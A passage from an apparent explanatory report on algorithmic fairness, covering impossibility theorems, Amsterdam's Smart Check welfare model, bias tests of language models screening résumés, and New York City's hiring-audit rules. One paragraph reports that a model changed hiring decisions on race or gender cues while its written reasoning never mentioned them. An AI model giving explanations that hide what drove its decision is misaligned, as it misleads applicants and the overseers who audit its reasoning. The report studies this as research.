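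The theorem that gives the paper its title is broader. If the two groups' data differ in any way, even when their base rates are equal, then however many criteria a system meets, it violates at least one other. The proof counts any average that can be compared between the groups as a criterion, including averages that have no bearing on how anybody is treated, so the violation may be harmless. Still, the theorem shows that passing a checklist can't certify a system as fair. Matsui Smola and Smola also found that adding well-chosen criteria shrinks the largest difference that can go undetected.

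### Whether the criteria are requirements of fairness

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) draws the usual lesson that no perfect metric exists and practitioners must choose which ethical trade-offs to make. That lesson assumes that violating each criterion is unfair. *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) argues that this assumption is false for every criterion except perhaps calibration.

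Hedden argues from an imaginary case in which each person receives a random coin, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and is then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. An algorithm predicts whose coins will land heads. It uses the number on the label as the score and predicts heads if the number is above 0.5. No other method could do better, and the room plays no part in the prediction. Suppose the coins then land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

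| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| Base rate (heads) | 50% | 50% |
| Selection rate | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Share missed | 10% | 40% |
| Predictive value | 75% | 60% |

The base rates are equal, but every figure below them differs because room A happens to contain coins that are easier to predict. The algorithm doesn't treat anyone unfairly because of their room, so Hedden concludes that unequal error rates, selection rates and predictive values are not in themselves unfair, though they may be evidence of unfairness. The example doesn't rule out calibration as a fairness criterion, since a score of 0.75 means the same thing in either room.

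Hedden acknowledges limits to this argument. Rooms have no history of oppression and don't affect how coins land, whereas race shapes people's lives and the records a model learns from. The argument also applies only to predictions. A court might have good reason to change or abandon a fair score because of what happens to the people it scores, or to keep the score and change how judges use it.

*People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarises one reply, which Hertweck developed with Eleonora Viganò, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi. They argue that the label on a coin describes that particular coin, while most machine-learning systems judge a person by generalising from others. A defendant who will never reoffend may get a high COMPAS score because other people with similar answers did reoffend. The defendant then has a complaint that nobody in Hedden's rooms has, which makes the rate of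 such mistakes in each group more important.

Another reply is that fairness may not require calibration. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that we don't regard a lack of calibration as proof of unfair bias in ordinary hiring, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different. Calibration is also not sufficient for fairness, as Hedden accepts. If a court gave every Black defendant in Broward County a score of 51% and every White defendant 39%, the scores would be perfectly calibrated by race but would reflect nothing else about each person. The hospital score described earlier was also close to calibrated, but for cost instead of illness.

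There are also separate reasons to doubt that error rates must be equal. *Algorithmic Fairness with Monotone Likelihood Ratios* (2025) notes that the rates depend on people far from the threshold, whose cases were never in doubt. Adding 500 obviously sound claims to the group with a false positive rate of 30% would halve that rate without changing how anyone is treated. The paper also notes that equalising error rates can require a developer to randomise some of a model's predictions, which is hard to defend to the people affected. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, thinks the whole debate is misdirected, because the statistical properties of algorithms have at best a "nebulous relationship" with what happens to people.

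Hedden's example shows that a gap in error rates doesn't prove unfairness, but it can't establish that COMPAS is fair, because nobody knows whether COMPAS's inputs are as unobjectionable as the coin labels in the example. Unequal error rates are therefore better treated as a reason to investigate. The example also weakens the link between the theorem and the claim that bias can never be removed. The theorem guarantees that some measure will differ between groups with different base rates, but whether that difference is bias depends on the reference standard.

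### Nearly equal figures

Even someone who accepts all the criteria may not need exact equality. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) allowed false positive rates, false negative rates and predictive values to each differ between groups by up to five percentage points. They found many combinations that meet these limits when base rates differ by 10 points, and sometimes when they differ by 20.

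The COMPAS base rates fall within that range. If the figures for White defendants stayed the same, a predictive value of 64%, a false positive rate of 28.3% and a share of reoffenders missed of 52.5% for Black defendants would satisfy Chouldechova's equation and keep all three gaps below five points. But the court would then miss over half of Black reoffenders, compared with 28% before. Satisfying the equation also doesn't guarantee that anyone could build a score that performs this way.

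Bell and colleagues examined five datasets on school exams, loans, diabetes, and employment and other census outcomes. For each of 32 combinations of an outcome and an attribute such as sex or race, they searched for a set of people to select that would keep all three gaps small without lowering the predictive value. They found one in all but three combinations. One exception was a German exam in Ukraine, where the base rates were 27% for rural pupils and 9% for urban ones. In the diabetes data, the base rates were 90% for women and 45% for men, and a solution existed only if the system selected between 5% and 10% of patients.

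The search picked people whose outcomes were already on record, an advantage no real model has. It shows that a suitable selection exists, but not that a model could find it from the features alone. The five-point tolerance also allows large relative differences when rates are low. False positive rates of 2% and 7% fall within it, but one group's members are three and a half times as likely to be wrongly flagged. The task gets harder as groups become more specific, because base rates differ at least as much between groups defined by combinations such as race and sex as between the sexes or races alone.

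This is consistent with the work of Kleinberg and colleagues, who also proved an approximate version of their theorem. As the permitted gaps shrink towards zero, either the base rates must converge or the predictions must become nearly perfect. With a permitted gap of five points, the criteria can still be met together when base rates differ and predictions are imperfect.

### Improving every figure at once

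A developer can improve all the figures for both groups, even though the theorem rules out making them all equal. In the earlier example, with base rates of 50% and 20%, a better model might raise the predictive value from 70% to 90% and cut the share missed from 30% to 10% in both groups. The false positive rates would then fall from 30% and 7.5% to 10% and 2.5%. The gap between them would shrink from 22.5 percentage points to 7.5, but the ratio would still be four to one, and it would stay there as long as the groups kept these base rates and the other two figures were equal across them. Whether an agency appears to have reduced the disparity therefore depends on whether it reports the difference or the ratio.

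Elzayn and Goldin generalized this to scores that are calibrated across the whole population. They show that a weighted sum of the violations of calibration and the two balance conditions equals the score's mean squared error multiplied by a measure of how differently the groups' outcomes are distributed. In the example, one group makes up 71% of the people who warrant a flag and 38% of those who don't, so this measure is 0.33. Halving the squared error halves the sum. When they tried common fairness corrections on benchmark data, many mostly exchanged one violation for another, and those that made the score less accurate tended to increase the sum. The sum can be small even when individual violations are large, because violations in opposite directions cancel out.

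Base rates may also change. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) models people who adjust their behavior to the rule, and shows that a designer can then choose a rule that achieves both equal error rates and equal predictive values. Chouldechova's equation implies that an imperfect rule can do this only if it makes the base rates equal. A welfare agency might also narrow the difference in base rates without changing its model. If one group's claims contain more honest mistakes because the form is hard to follow, a clearer form would reduce that difference, and with it the gap in false positives that no choice of threshold could remove.

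## What correction removes and what it leaves

A clearer claim form can change a group's base rate, but most developers who find a gap start with the model. They can change its training data, its training objective, or the decisions people base on its scores.

### Three places to correct a model

Correcting the data means changing the examples before fitting starts. A developer can collect more cases from an underrepresented group, replace a misleading label, add artificial cases, or give some cases more weight. The hospital score's manufacturer changed the label, predicting a mix of health and cost instead of cost alone.

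A developer can correct the objective, which is the quantity the computer minimises, by adding a penalty for the gap between groups, G, to the average error, E. The computer then minimises E + λG, where λ sets how much the gap counts. Suppose one model is wrong in 12% of cases and has a seven-point gap between the groups' false positive rates, while another is wrong in 13% and has a two-point gap. If λ is 0.1, the totals are 12.7 and 13.2, so the computer selects the more accurate model. If λ is 0.5, the totals are 15.5 and 14, so it selects the more equal one. Whoever sets λ decides how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap.

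Correcting the decisions means changing the threshold for one group without changing the model. In the example of 1,000 welfare claims, suppose the agency raises group B's threshold so that the model flags 80 people instead of 120, and the number flagged correctly falls from 76 to 60. Group B's false positive rate falls from 11% to 5% and its predictive value rises from 63% to 75%, both close to group A's 4% and 80%. But the agency misses 16 more bad claims. It must also know each claimant's group when it makes the decision, and it will treat two people with the same score differently because of their group. Corrections to the data or the objective usually need that information only during training.

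### How reweighting works

Reweighting corrects the data without changing any record. The developer gives each past case a weight, and the computer multiplies the model's error on that case by the weight during fitting. The weights are usually chosen to remove the association between group and label. Suppose a city has records of 1,000 applications it investigated, and its staff judged 480 of them (48%) worth investigating.

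| | Western nationality | Non-Western nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Past cases | 600 | 400 |
| Worth investigating | 240 (40%) | 240 (60%) |
| Not worth investigating | 360 | 160 |
| Expected number worth investigating, at 48% | 288 | 192 |
| Expected number not worth investigating, at 52% | 312 | 208 |
| Weight if worth investigating | 288 / 240 = 1.2 | 192 / 240 = 0.8 |
| Weight if not | 312 / 360 = 0.87 | 208 / 160 = 1.3 |

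If nationality and label were unrelated, 48% of each group would carry the label. The weight for each combination of nationality and label is the number of cases expected on that assumption, divided by the number in the records. In training, a mistake about a non-Western applicant with a sound application now counts as 1.3 mistakes instead of 1, and a mistake about one with a bad application counts as 0.8. A feature that predicted the label mainly because it was more common among non-Western applicants loses most of its influence, and those applicants' scores tend to fall.

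The weights equalise the labels in the training data, which doesn't guarantee equal errors in the finished model. They also remove the difference between 40% and 60%, whatever its cause. This is an improvement if investigators had wrongly labelled many non-Western applicants, but if the difference was real, the model loses accurate information.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam used reweighting on Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications its investigators should examine. The city began designing it in 2019, hoping to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of the cases it investigated, and avoid the bias that had discredited other Dutch systems. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how reporters asked for the city's code and documents in January 2023 and received them at once.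 The city later ran the reporters' tests on its data and gave them the totals.

A caseworker normally reads each application and passes doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. Smart Check was to take over the caseworker's first sorting. It used 15 features, including earlier benefits, the applicant's total assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. People could trace the model's predictions back to individual features. The city sent every application scoring above 0.56 for investigation.

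The training data came from 3,400 past investigations, each labelled by whether the application had been "investigation worthy", a judgement the city admitted was subjective. The data also didn't reflect typical applicants, because more than half of the training cases were labelled investigation worthy, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with.

In May 2022 the city ran the first model on applications from the previous year. Investigators re-examined the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Whether Dutch or non-Dutch applicants fared worse depended on the measure.

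| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrong flags among those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Among applicants with sound applications, non-Dutch applicants were 1.7 times as likely as Dutch applicants to be investigated, but flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong. These figures imply that the base rate of unsound applications was about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants, so this is the conflict that Chouldechova's equation describes.

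The city chose to equalise the second row, the share of each group that was wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected the last row because it saw that as a measure of efficiency more than of harm to vulnerable groups. The choice is defensible, but the chosen measure understates the risk to honest applicants in a group with a high base rate, because the denominator includes people whose applications did need checking. With base rates of 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants, equal shares would still leave an honest non-Dutch applicant about 1.3 times as likely to be flagged as an honest Dutch one.

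By the city's own measure, the first model wrongly flagged non-Western applicants almost twice as often as Western ones, and men 14% more often than women. That same month, the City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) explained that bias often comes from a model using sensitive information such as age or gender, but Smart Check used neither. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they were instead more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

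The developers then reweighted the training data by Western and non-Western nationality, in the directions shown in the worked example. Afterwards the two groups had almost the same share of wrongly flagged applicants, and the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants had also closed. The team did not try to correct the gap between men and women, which remained.

Reweighting widened another gap in false positive rates, which were already higher for full-time parents than for other applicants. The city didn't notice because its bias analysis had not covered whether applicants had children. No parent had complained, but the reporters found the wider gap in the totals the city had sent them.

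*Quota-based debiasing can decrease representation of already underrepresented groups* (2020) describes one way this can happen, which it calls the debiasing paradox. A developer corrects for one attribute but ignores another that is linked to it, which in the paper's example is parenthood. Suppose an employer pays €100 a day to people without caring duties and €80 to people with them, regardless of sex. If 60 of 100 women and 20 of 100 men care for children, women average €88 and men €96. Adding €8 to every woman's pay equalises the averages. But men who care for children still get €80, while women without caring duties now get €108, so the largest gap between two workers has grown from €20 to €28. Nobody has shown that this happened to parents in Amsterdam, though it would fit if parenthood and nationality were linked among the applicants.

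Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned officials in writing that reweighting by migration background might help migrants on average while the model still discriminated against migrant women, and that such biases would be hard to detect. The Participation Council, a 15-member body that included benefit recipients, had persuaded the city to drop age and some other variables. But in March 2022 it called for an end to the whole experiment, arguing that checking everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

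### The pilot

Amsterdam tested the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023. The city's *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's public register of algorithms, dates the pilot from April to July, while Lighthouse Reports gives June to August.

The bias came back in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch ones. The model also flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly better at finding the applications that needed checking, although internal tests had suggested a 20% gain in accuracy.

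The model probably flagged too many people because it learned from data in which half the cases were bad, which would lead it to overestimate the risk among ordinary applicants. Lighthouse Reports notes that a higher threshold would have fixed this. The reversal is harder to explain, though part of it could be chance. If the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a difference at least that large would turn up about one time in six even with an unbiased model. With more wrong flags, chance becomes a less plausible explanation. The standard for a wrong flag may also have changed, since a flag counted as wrong when enforcement staff disagreed with it, and their judgement was as subjective as the original labels. The new pattern matched the one the city had found among its caseworkers.

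The project manager wanted another 12 months of testing, but the responsible official, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the pilot in November 2023. The city had by then spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultants Deloitte. Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, even though it had found in its own analysis that they were biased against women and Dutch nationals. The register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but still includes the claim, which was true in the tests before the pilot, that it treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

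The evidence is limited because the reporters never saw individual records and the city could not fully reproduce its earlier results when it re-ran parts of its analysis. Still, both the city and the reporters describe the gap closing in the test data and a new one appearing in the pilot. The correction worked on the cases available before release but failed on new ones, and the city discovered the failure only because it kept measuring.

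### Whether closing one gap always opens another

Lighthouse Reports compares fairness corrections to whack-a-mole. It says that when base rates differ between groups, reducing bias by one definition "will always result in increased bias according to another definition". In particular, it says that narrowing the gap in false positive rates must widen the gap in selection rates, in the share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged, or in both.

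Something like this happened in Amsterdam, where the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially. Flags on non-Dutch applicants were already more reliable than flags on Dutch applicants. Lowering non-Dutch applicants' scores probably removed their most doubtful flags first, which made the remaining ones even more reliable.

But Smart Check's figures show that the rule is false. Suppose the city had kept the first model and withdrawn a random quarter of the flags on non-Dutch applicants.

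| | Dutch | Non-Dutch, first model | Non-Dutch, a quarter of flags withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 34.6% | 53.0% | 39.8% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% | 13.3% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% | 32.9% |
| Wrong flags among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Share missed | 55.6% | 40.8% | 55.6% |

Four of the five gaps shrink and the other stays the same. A random lottery by nationality would be hard to defend, and the city would miss more bad applications. One other measure gets worse. Among unflagged applicants, the share with bad applications rises from 52% to 55% in the non-Dutch group, compared with 40% in the Dutch group. A more accurate model can avoid this. The improved model in the earlier example, with base rates of 50% and 20%, widened none of these gaps. The impossibility theorem rules out closing every gap completely,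 but it doesn't determine whether the others widen or narrow when one narrows.

Lighthouse Reports also says that focusing on one group can make things worse for others, and the evidence for this claim is stronger. *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes* (2023) applied existing correction methods to one attribute, such as sex, and measured fairness on another, such as race. According to the summary in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026), fairness on the other attribute fell in 57.5% of cases on average, and in 88.3% in the worst set.

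The result depends partly on how much the disadvantaged groups overlap. If everyone disadvantaged by sex were also disadvantaged by race, correcting for one would correct for both. The weaker that overlap, the more the methods reduced fairness on the ignored attribute. The method also matters, because balancing the data by sex can leave them more unbalanced by race. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) compared seven methods and found that five had side effects of no more than 5% on the attribute they did not target, while the other two, which generate artificial data to balance the groups, did more harm. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* also cites healthcare research in which correcting for several attributes at once gave more balanced improvements. Amsterdam could have included parenthood in its correction if it had considered it.

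Correction can also shift outcomes between people without improving the model. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) tested seven correction methods on 12 tasks with more than one sensitive attribute. The methods tended to lower the selection rate of the most privileged group and raise the rates of the two least privileged. The share of deserving cases selected and the false positive rate rose or fell with the selection rate. Earlier research on image and text systems, by contrast, had found that corrections usually made the most privileged group worse off without helping the least privileged, a result critics call levelling down.

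Even the choice of who gains and who loses from a correction can be arbitrary. *When mitigating bias is unfair* (2023) points out that two corrected models can satisfy the same fairness criterion while changing different people's outcomes. For example, a developer can equalise hiring rates by rejecting a man whom the original model would have accepted, or by accepting a woman it would have rejected. Reporting only the final gap in hiring rates doesn't explain to the people affected why their outcomes changed.

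### Language models that read résumés

Employers increasingly use language models, the systems behind chatbots, to read job applications. They rarely train these models themselves, so they can't reweight the data or add a penalty. The developer can, because it fits the model to a vast body of text and then trains the model further on examples of preferred answers. Testers usually see only the finished product, and they look for bias with paired tests.

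In the largest of these tests, a gap disappeared. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of applicants for about 6,000 real US job postings. The applicants in each pair differed only in name, with one name typical of Black Americans and the other of White Americans. The models had to answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview.

| Model | Race gap (positive favours White names) | Gender gap (positive favours men) |
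|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | +2.12 points | +1.92 points |
| The other 12 models | −3.01 points to no measurable gap | −5.80 points to no measurable gap |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | −0.14 points (not measurable) | +0.11 points (not measurable) |

The 2023 model's race gap was larger than the 1.6 points an earlier field experiment had found among human recruiters at 108 large US companies. None of the later models favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names by a statistically significant margin, though two of those results were weak enough to be chance, given how many models the researchers tested. Gao and colleagues think developers' further training first pushed the models past neutrality and later brought some of them back. The results fit this explanation, but the researchers did not test it.

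The test found no measurable gap for GPT-5.4-mini, although an earlier product from the same company had one. The margin of error for the 2023 model was about 0.3 points either way, so a test of this size would miss only small differences. The result counts against the claim that developers can never remove bias, at least for callbacks by race and by gender on this test.

A race gap near zero does not show that names had no effect on the decisions. The gap depends only on the pairs in which the two applicants got different answers, and every later model gave different answers in at least 547 pairs, or 2.3% of the total. In those pairs, GPT-5.4-mini chose the applicant with the Black name about as often as the one with the White name, so the differences almost cancelled out. An individual applicant could still have lost an interview because of a name. An average across all Black names can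 also hide a gap that affects only Black men. An and colleagues found such a gap in a test of about 361,000 résumés.

A model's bias can also differ from one question to another. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, asked older models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, three questions about the same résumés. Averaged over the models, women were 14% more likely to be hired than otherwise identical men and got higher ratings for their qualifications. Yet most of the models offered women less pay, and the overall gap was under three cents in the dollar. A tester who asked only about hiring would have concluded that the models favoured women.

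Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, found a more consistent pay gap. They took 2,484 anonymous résumés and made twelve versions of each, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, with the same work history, education and skills. Five models estimated a salary for every version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training. The average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role.

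The men's and women's résumés differed in wording as well as name. The men's used words such as "decisive" and the women's used words such as "empathetic", because people often describe men and women that way. To separate the effect of wording from that of stated gender, the researchers swapped the wording on 300 résumés and retested four of the models. The male-coded wording raised the pay estimate in all eight combinations of model and role. A male name, title and pronouns raised it in only four, and for GPT-4o-mini they made no measurable difference in either role. A test that changed only names would have found no pay gap in that model. It is less clear whether the effect of the wording is bias, since an employer might reasonably value decisiveness, but an applicant whose referees habitually call women "empathetic" would still lose money.

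This is compatible with the result for GPT-5.4-mini, because Keita and colleagues tested older or smaller models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral) and asked about pay instead of interviews. GPT-5.4-mini showed no gap on the interview test, but neither study tested it on pay, so we don't know whether it would show a gap there.

A model's bias can depend as much on the job posting as on the applicant. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, gave six small models job postings with varied wording and stated each candidate's gender or race outright. Words such as "competitive" lowered the scores of female candidates, while words such as "supportive" partly reversed the effect. Postings that asked for a "seamless cultural fit" lowered the scores of candidates who were not White. An employer that tests a model for bias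 on one posting therefore learns little about how the model will score candidates for another.

### Instructions and internal edits

The simplest correction an employer can make is to tell the model not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested four such instructions, from a short reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fairness principles. In simple tests, the instructions kept racial and gender gaps in interview rates close to zero. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With the same instructions in place, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, consistently favouring Black over White candidates and women over men. In one model,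 Mistral Small, the gap grew from 2 points to 11.

Asking models to explain themselves before deciding did not reliably reduce bias. It removed a gap of 6 to 9 points in three commercial models, but the gap returned when they were told to select only the top 10%. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the signs of race or gender changed, and its reasoning never mentioned either. An employer who checks a model's explanations for bias could therefore miss a gap of ten points.

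Karvonen and Marks had more success with editing the model's internal calculations. As a language model reads a text, it turns each piece into a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers ran the model on texts about White people and texts about Black people, averaged the activations for each set, and took the difference, which gives a direction associated with race. They then measured how far any new text lay along that direction and moved it to the midpoint between the two groups. If texts about White people averaged 3 on this scale and texts about Black people averaged 1, every text would be set to 2. The formula is

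v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

where v is the list of activations, u the direction (scaled to length 1), v · u the text's position along it, and b the midpoint. The edit applies at every layer of the model and leaves everything at right angles to the direction unchanged.

With the edit, gaps were typically under 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The directions came from simple invented texts, but the edit also worked on real résumés, including ones where the only hint of race was membership of a college's alumni network. Scores on a standard test of general knowledge fell by less than half a point for two of the four models, and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the other two. An employer needs access to the model's internals to make the edit, which sellers of closed models don't usually give. The study covered only Black and White candidates and men and women, and it examined race and gender separately.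 Small gaps by race and by gender don't guarantee a small gap for Black women.

### What anonymous résumés still reveal

Many employers already remove names from applications, an older remedy that fails if the rest of the résumé gives the same information. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested this in Singapore with 4,100 résumés that had no names but listed languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. The 18 models they tested could identify the intended ethnicity almost perfectly, mainly from the languages. Hobbies and activities such as robotics or baking revealed gender, more so in combination than singly.

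The models also tended to rank résumés with Chinese or Caucasian markers highest and those with Malay or Indian markers lowest, even though the qualifications were identical. Asking for a short explanation before the verdict increased the average gap between the best- and worst-treated groups from 6.5 to 7.2 points in head-to-head comparisons, though some models improved.

An employer could respond by deleting the languages as well. Chen and Xiao (2026) tested whether that would be enough in *Beyond the Name*, using 620 résumés that all listed only English. Nine models still identified the intended background in 75.7% of cases, from descriptions of community work and interests. They were always right when the clues were obvious, but their success rate with faint clues ranged from 8.6% to 69%, depending on the model.

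This information had almost no effect on the scores. Chen and Xiao compared minority candidates with their Anglo-Australian counterparts and estimated any common effect at less than 0.13 points out of 100. They also found that a poorly designed test can create a gap. When the models had to choose between two résumés, one group's selection rate was only 0.39 times another's, which would look like severe discrimination. But the models were mostly picking whichever résumé came first or had more filled in. Once Chen and Xiao allowed ties, seven of the nine models returned a tie in at least 94% of comparisons, and the apparent discrimination disappeared.

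Tan and colleagues allowed ties and tried each pair in both orders, so this criticism does not refute their results. But one of their measures was how often a group reached the top score for a job, and on that measure a one-point difference can keep a candidate off the shortlist. Whether such a difference matters depends on how the employer uses the scores. It will affect few people if the employer interviews everyone above 70, but it can decide the outcome if the employer interviews only the top scorer.

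Applicants' own use of AI can put gender back into an anonymous résumé. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had several models write German résumés from 30 anonymous profiles, each combined with 40 names. They then deleted the names and neutralised gendered job titles. A simple word-counting program still correctly identified the gender of the original name in 82.5% of the résumés by GPT-4o-mini and 87.7% of those by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. It could hardly distinguish résumés written for German names from those written for Turkish names. The most useful clue was the word for "specialist". The models tended to use the neutral *Fachkraft* for women, and more often used *Fachmann* or, in Gemini's case, *Profi* for men. An employer would have to standardise such synonyms to hide gender from a screening model, and would still have to compare the model's decisions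 to find out whether it had been using them.

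## How a standard demographic audit works and what its averages hide

Employers usually use a demographic audit to compare a hiring tool's decisions across listed groups, such as sexes and races. An audit uses real applicants instead of pairs of invented ones, so it shows what the tool did in practice, but the groups may also differ in their qualifications. Most hiring audits compare selection rates, since employers rarely learn how well rejected applicants would have done the job.

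### From a list of applicants to a result

The auditor chooses the groups, calculates each one's selection rate, and divides it by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratio. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 calls for scrutiny. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) includes a worked example of a résumé-screening tool. These are four of the example's seven racial and ethnic groups.

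| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 797 | 412 | 51.7% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 408 | 204 | 50.0% | 0.97 |
| Asian | 616 | 302 | 49.0% | 0.95 |
| Black | 390 | 170 | 43.6% | 0.84 |

All four groups pass. Black applicants have the lowest ratio, and if the tool had selected them at the same rate as White applicants, it would have chosen 202 of them instead of 170.

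The auditor then checks whether chance could explain a gap. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, give the usual test:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate of the two groups combined. If the tool treated both groups alike, z would fall above 1.96 or below −1.96 by chance only 5% of the time. Under the EEOC's guidance, a gap counts as adverse impact only if the ratio is below 0.8 and z is at least 1.96.

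For Black and White applicants in the table, z is 2.6, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't count as adverse impact because the ratio is above 0.8. The city's example also includes a ratio below 0.8 that could be due to chance. The tool selected 7 of 17 Native American women, which is 0.79 times the rate for White men, the group with the highest selection rate when applicants are divided by both sex and race. For this gap, z is only 0.9, and selecting one more of these women would have raised the ratio to 0.90.

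A ratio of selection rates can also make a large gap look small when the tool selects most people. If it selects 98% of one group and 80% of another, the ratio is 0.82, which passes. But the tool rejects 2% of the first group and 20% of the second, a tenfold difference. An auditor who compared rejection rates would reach a different verdict from the same data.

### What New York City requires

Local Law 144 of 2021 prohibits employers in New York City from using an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor can't have helped build or use the tool and can't have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool.

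For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor must calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by the two combined. The city's example has 14 combined categories, such as Asian women and Hispanic men. The combined figures can reveal larger disparities than the separate ones. In a second example, a tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". The impact ratio is 0.82 for women and 0.65 for Asian applicants, but only 0.33 for Asian women, although that group has just 12 people.

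If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor calculates each group's scoring rate, which is the share of its members who score above the median for all applicants. This can miss a gap near the top. Suppose two groups have 100 applicants each, and 50 in each group score above the median. The ratio of their scoring rates is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, 16 from the first group and 4 from the second, the ratio of their interview rates is 0.25.

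The auditor may leave a category out of the impact-ratio calculations if it makes up less than 2% of the data. In the résumé example, three of the 14 combined categories fall below that threshold: Native American men, Native American women, and Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women. The published summary must still justify the omission and give the category's number of applicants and selection rate, so a reader can work out the ratio. The example also leaves out 250 people whose sex or race is unknown, and for them the auditor has to report only how many there were.

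The city took its categories from the EEO-1, a federal form on which large employers counted their staff by sex, race and ethnicity. The categories don't include age, disability or religion, so a tool that rejected every applicant over 50 could pass the audit. Black women over 50 are counted only in the figure for all Black women.

The rules also set no pass mark. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.33 can keep using the tool without breaking them, though it may face a discrimination claim. The rules cover a tool only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Bommasani and colleagues cite research which found that the law has had limited effect because employers decide for themselves whether it covers them. The published audits therefore come only from employers that decided they had to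 publish, and a jobseeker who finds no audit on a company's website can't tell whether the company has broken the law.

### How combining jobs hides a gap

An audit can calculate every ratio correctly and still miss a serious gap if it combines different jobs. Suppose 100 Black and 100 White people apply for warehouse jobs, and another 100 from each group apply for finance jobs.

| | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Lower rate divided by higher |
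|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.71 |
| Finance | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Both | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

The combined audit finds no difference between Black and White applicants, but separate audits find adverse impact against White applicants in the warehouse and against Black applicants in finance, each with a z of 2.9. A Black applicant rejected for a finance job is not helped by the higher selection rate for Black applicants in the warehouse.

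Combining results from different jobs can also create a gap that exists in none of them. Suppose the tool selects 70% of warehouse applicants and 30% of finance applicants, whatever their race. If 80 of 100 Black applicants apply for finance and 80 of 100 White applicants apply for the warehouse, with the rest applying for the other job, the tool selects 38% of the Black applicants and 62% of the White ones. The ratio of the two rates is 0.61, even though applicants for the same job have the same chance of being selected.

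New York's rules permit audits of this kind. In the résumé example, the vendor gives the auditor data "collected from multiple employers", and the auditor combines them in one set of tables, which can hide a gap at one company. An employer may rely on such an audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. The rules set only a minimum, and an auditor may separate the jobs, but Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's guidance does not address the difference between combined and separate ratios.

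### Four million applications through one vendor

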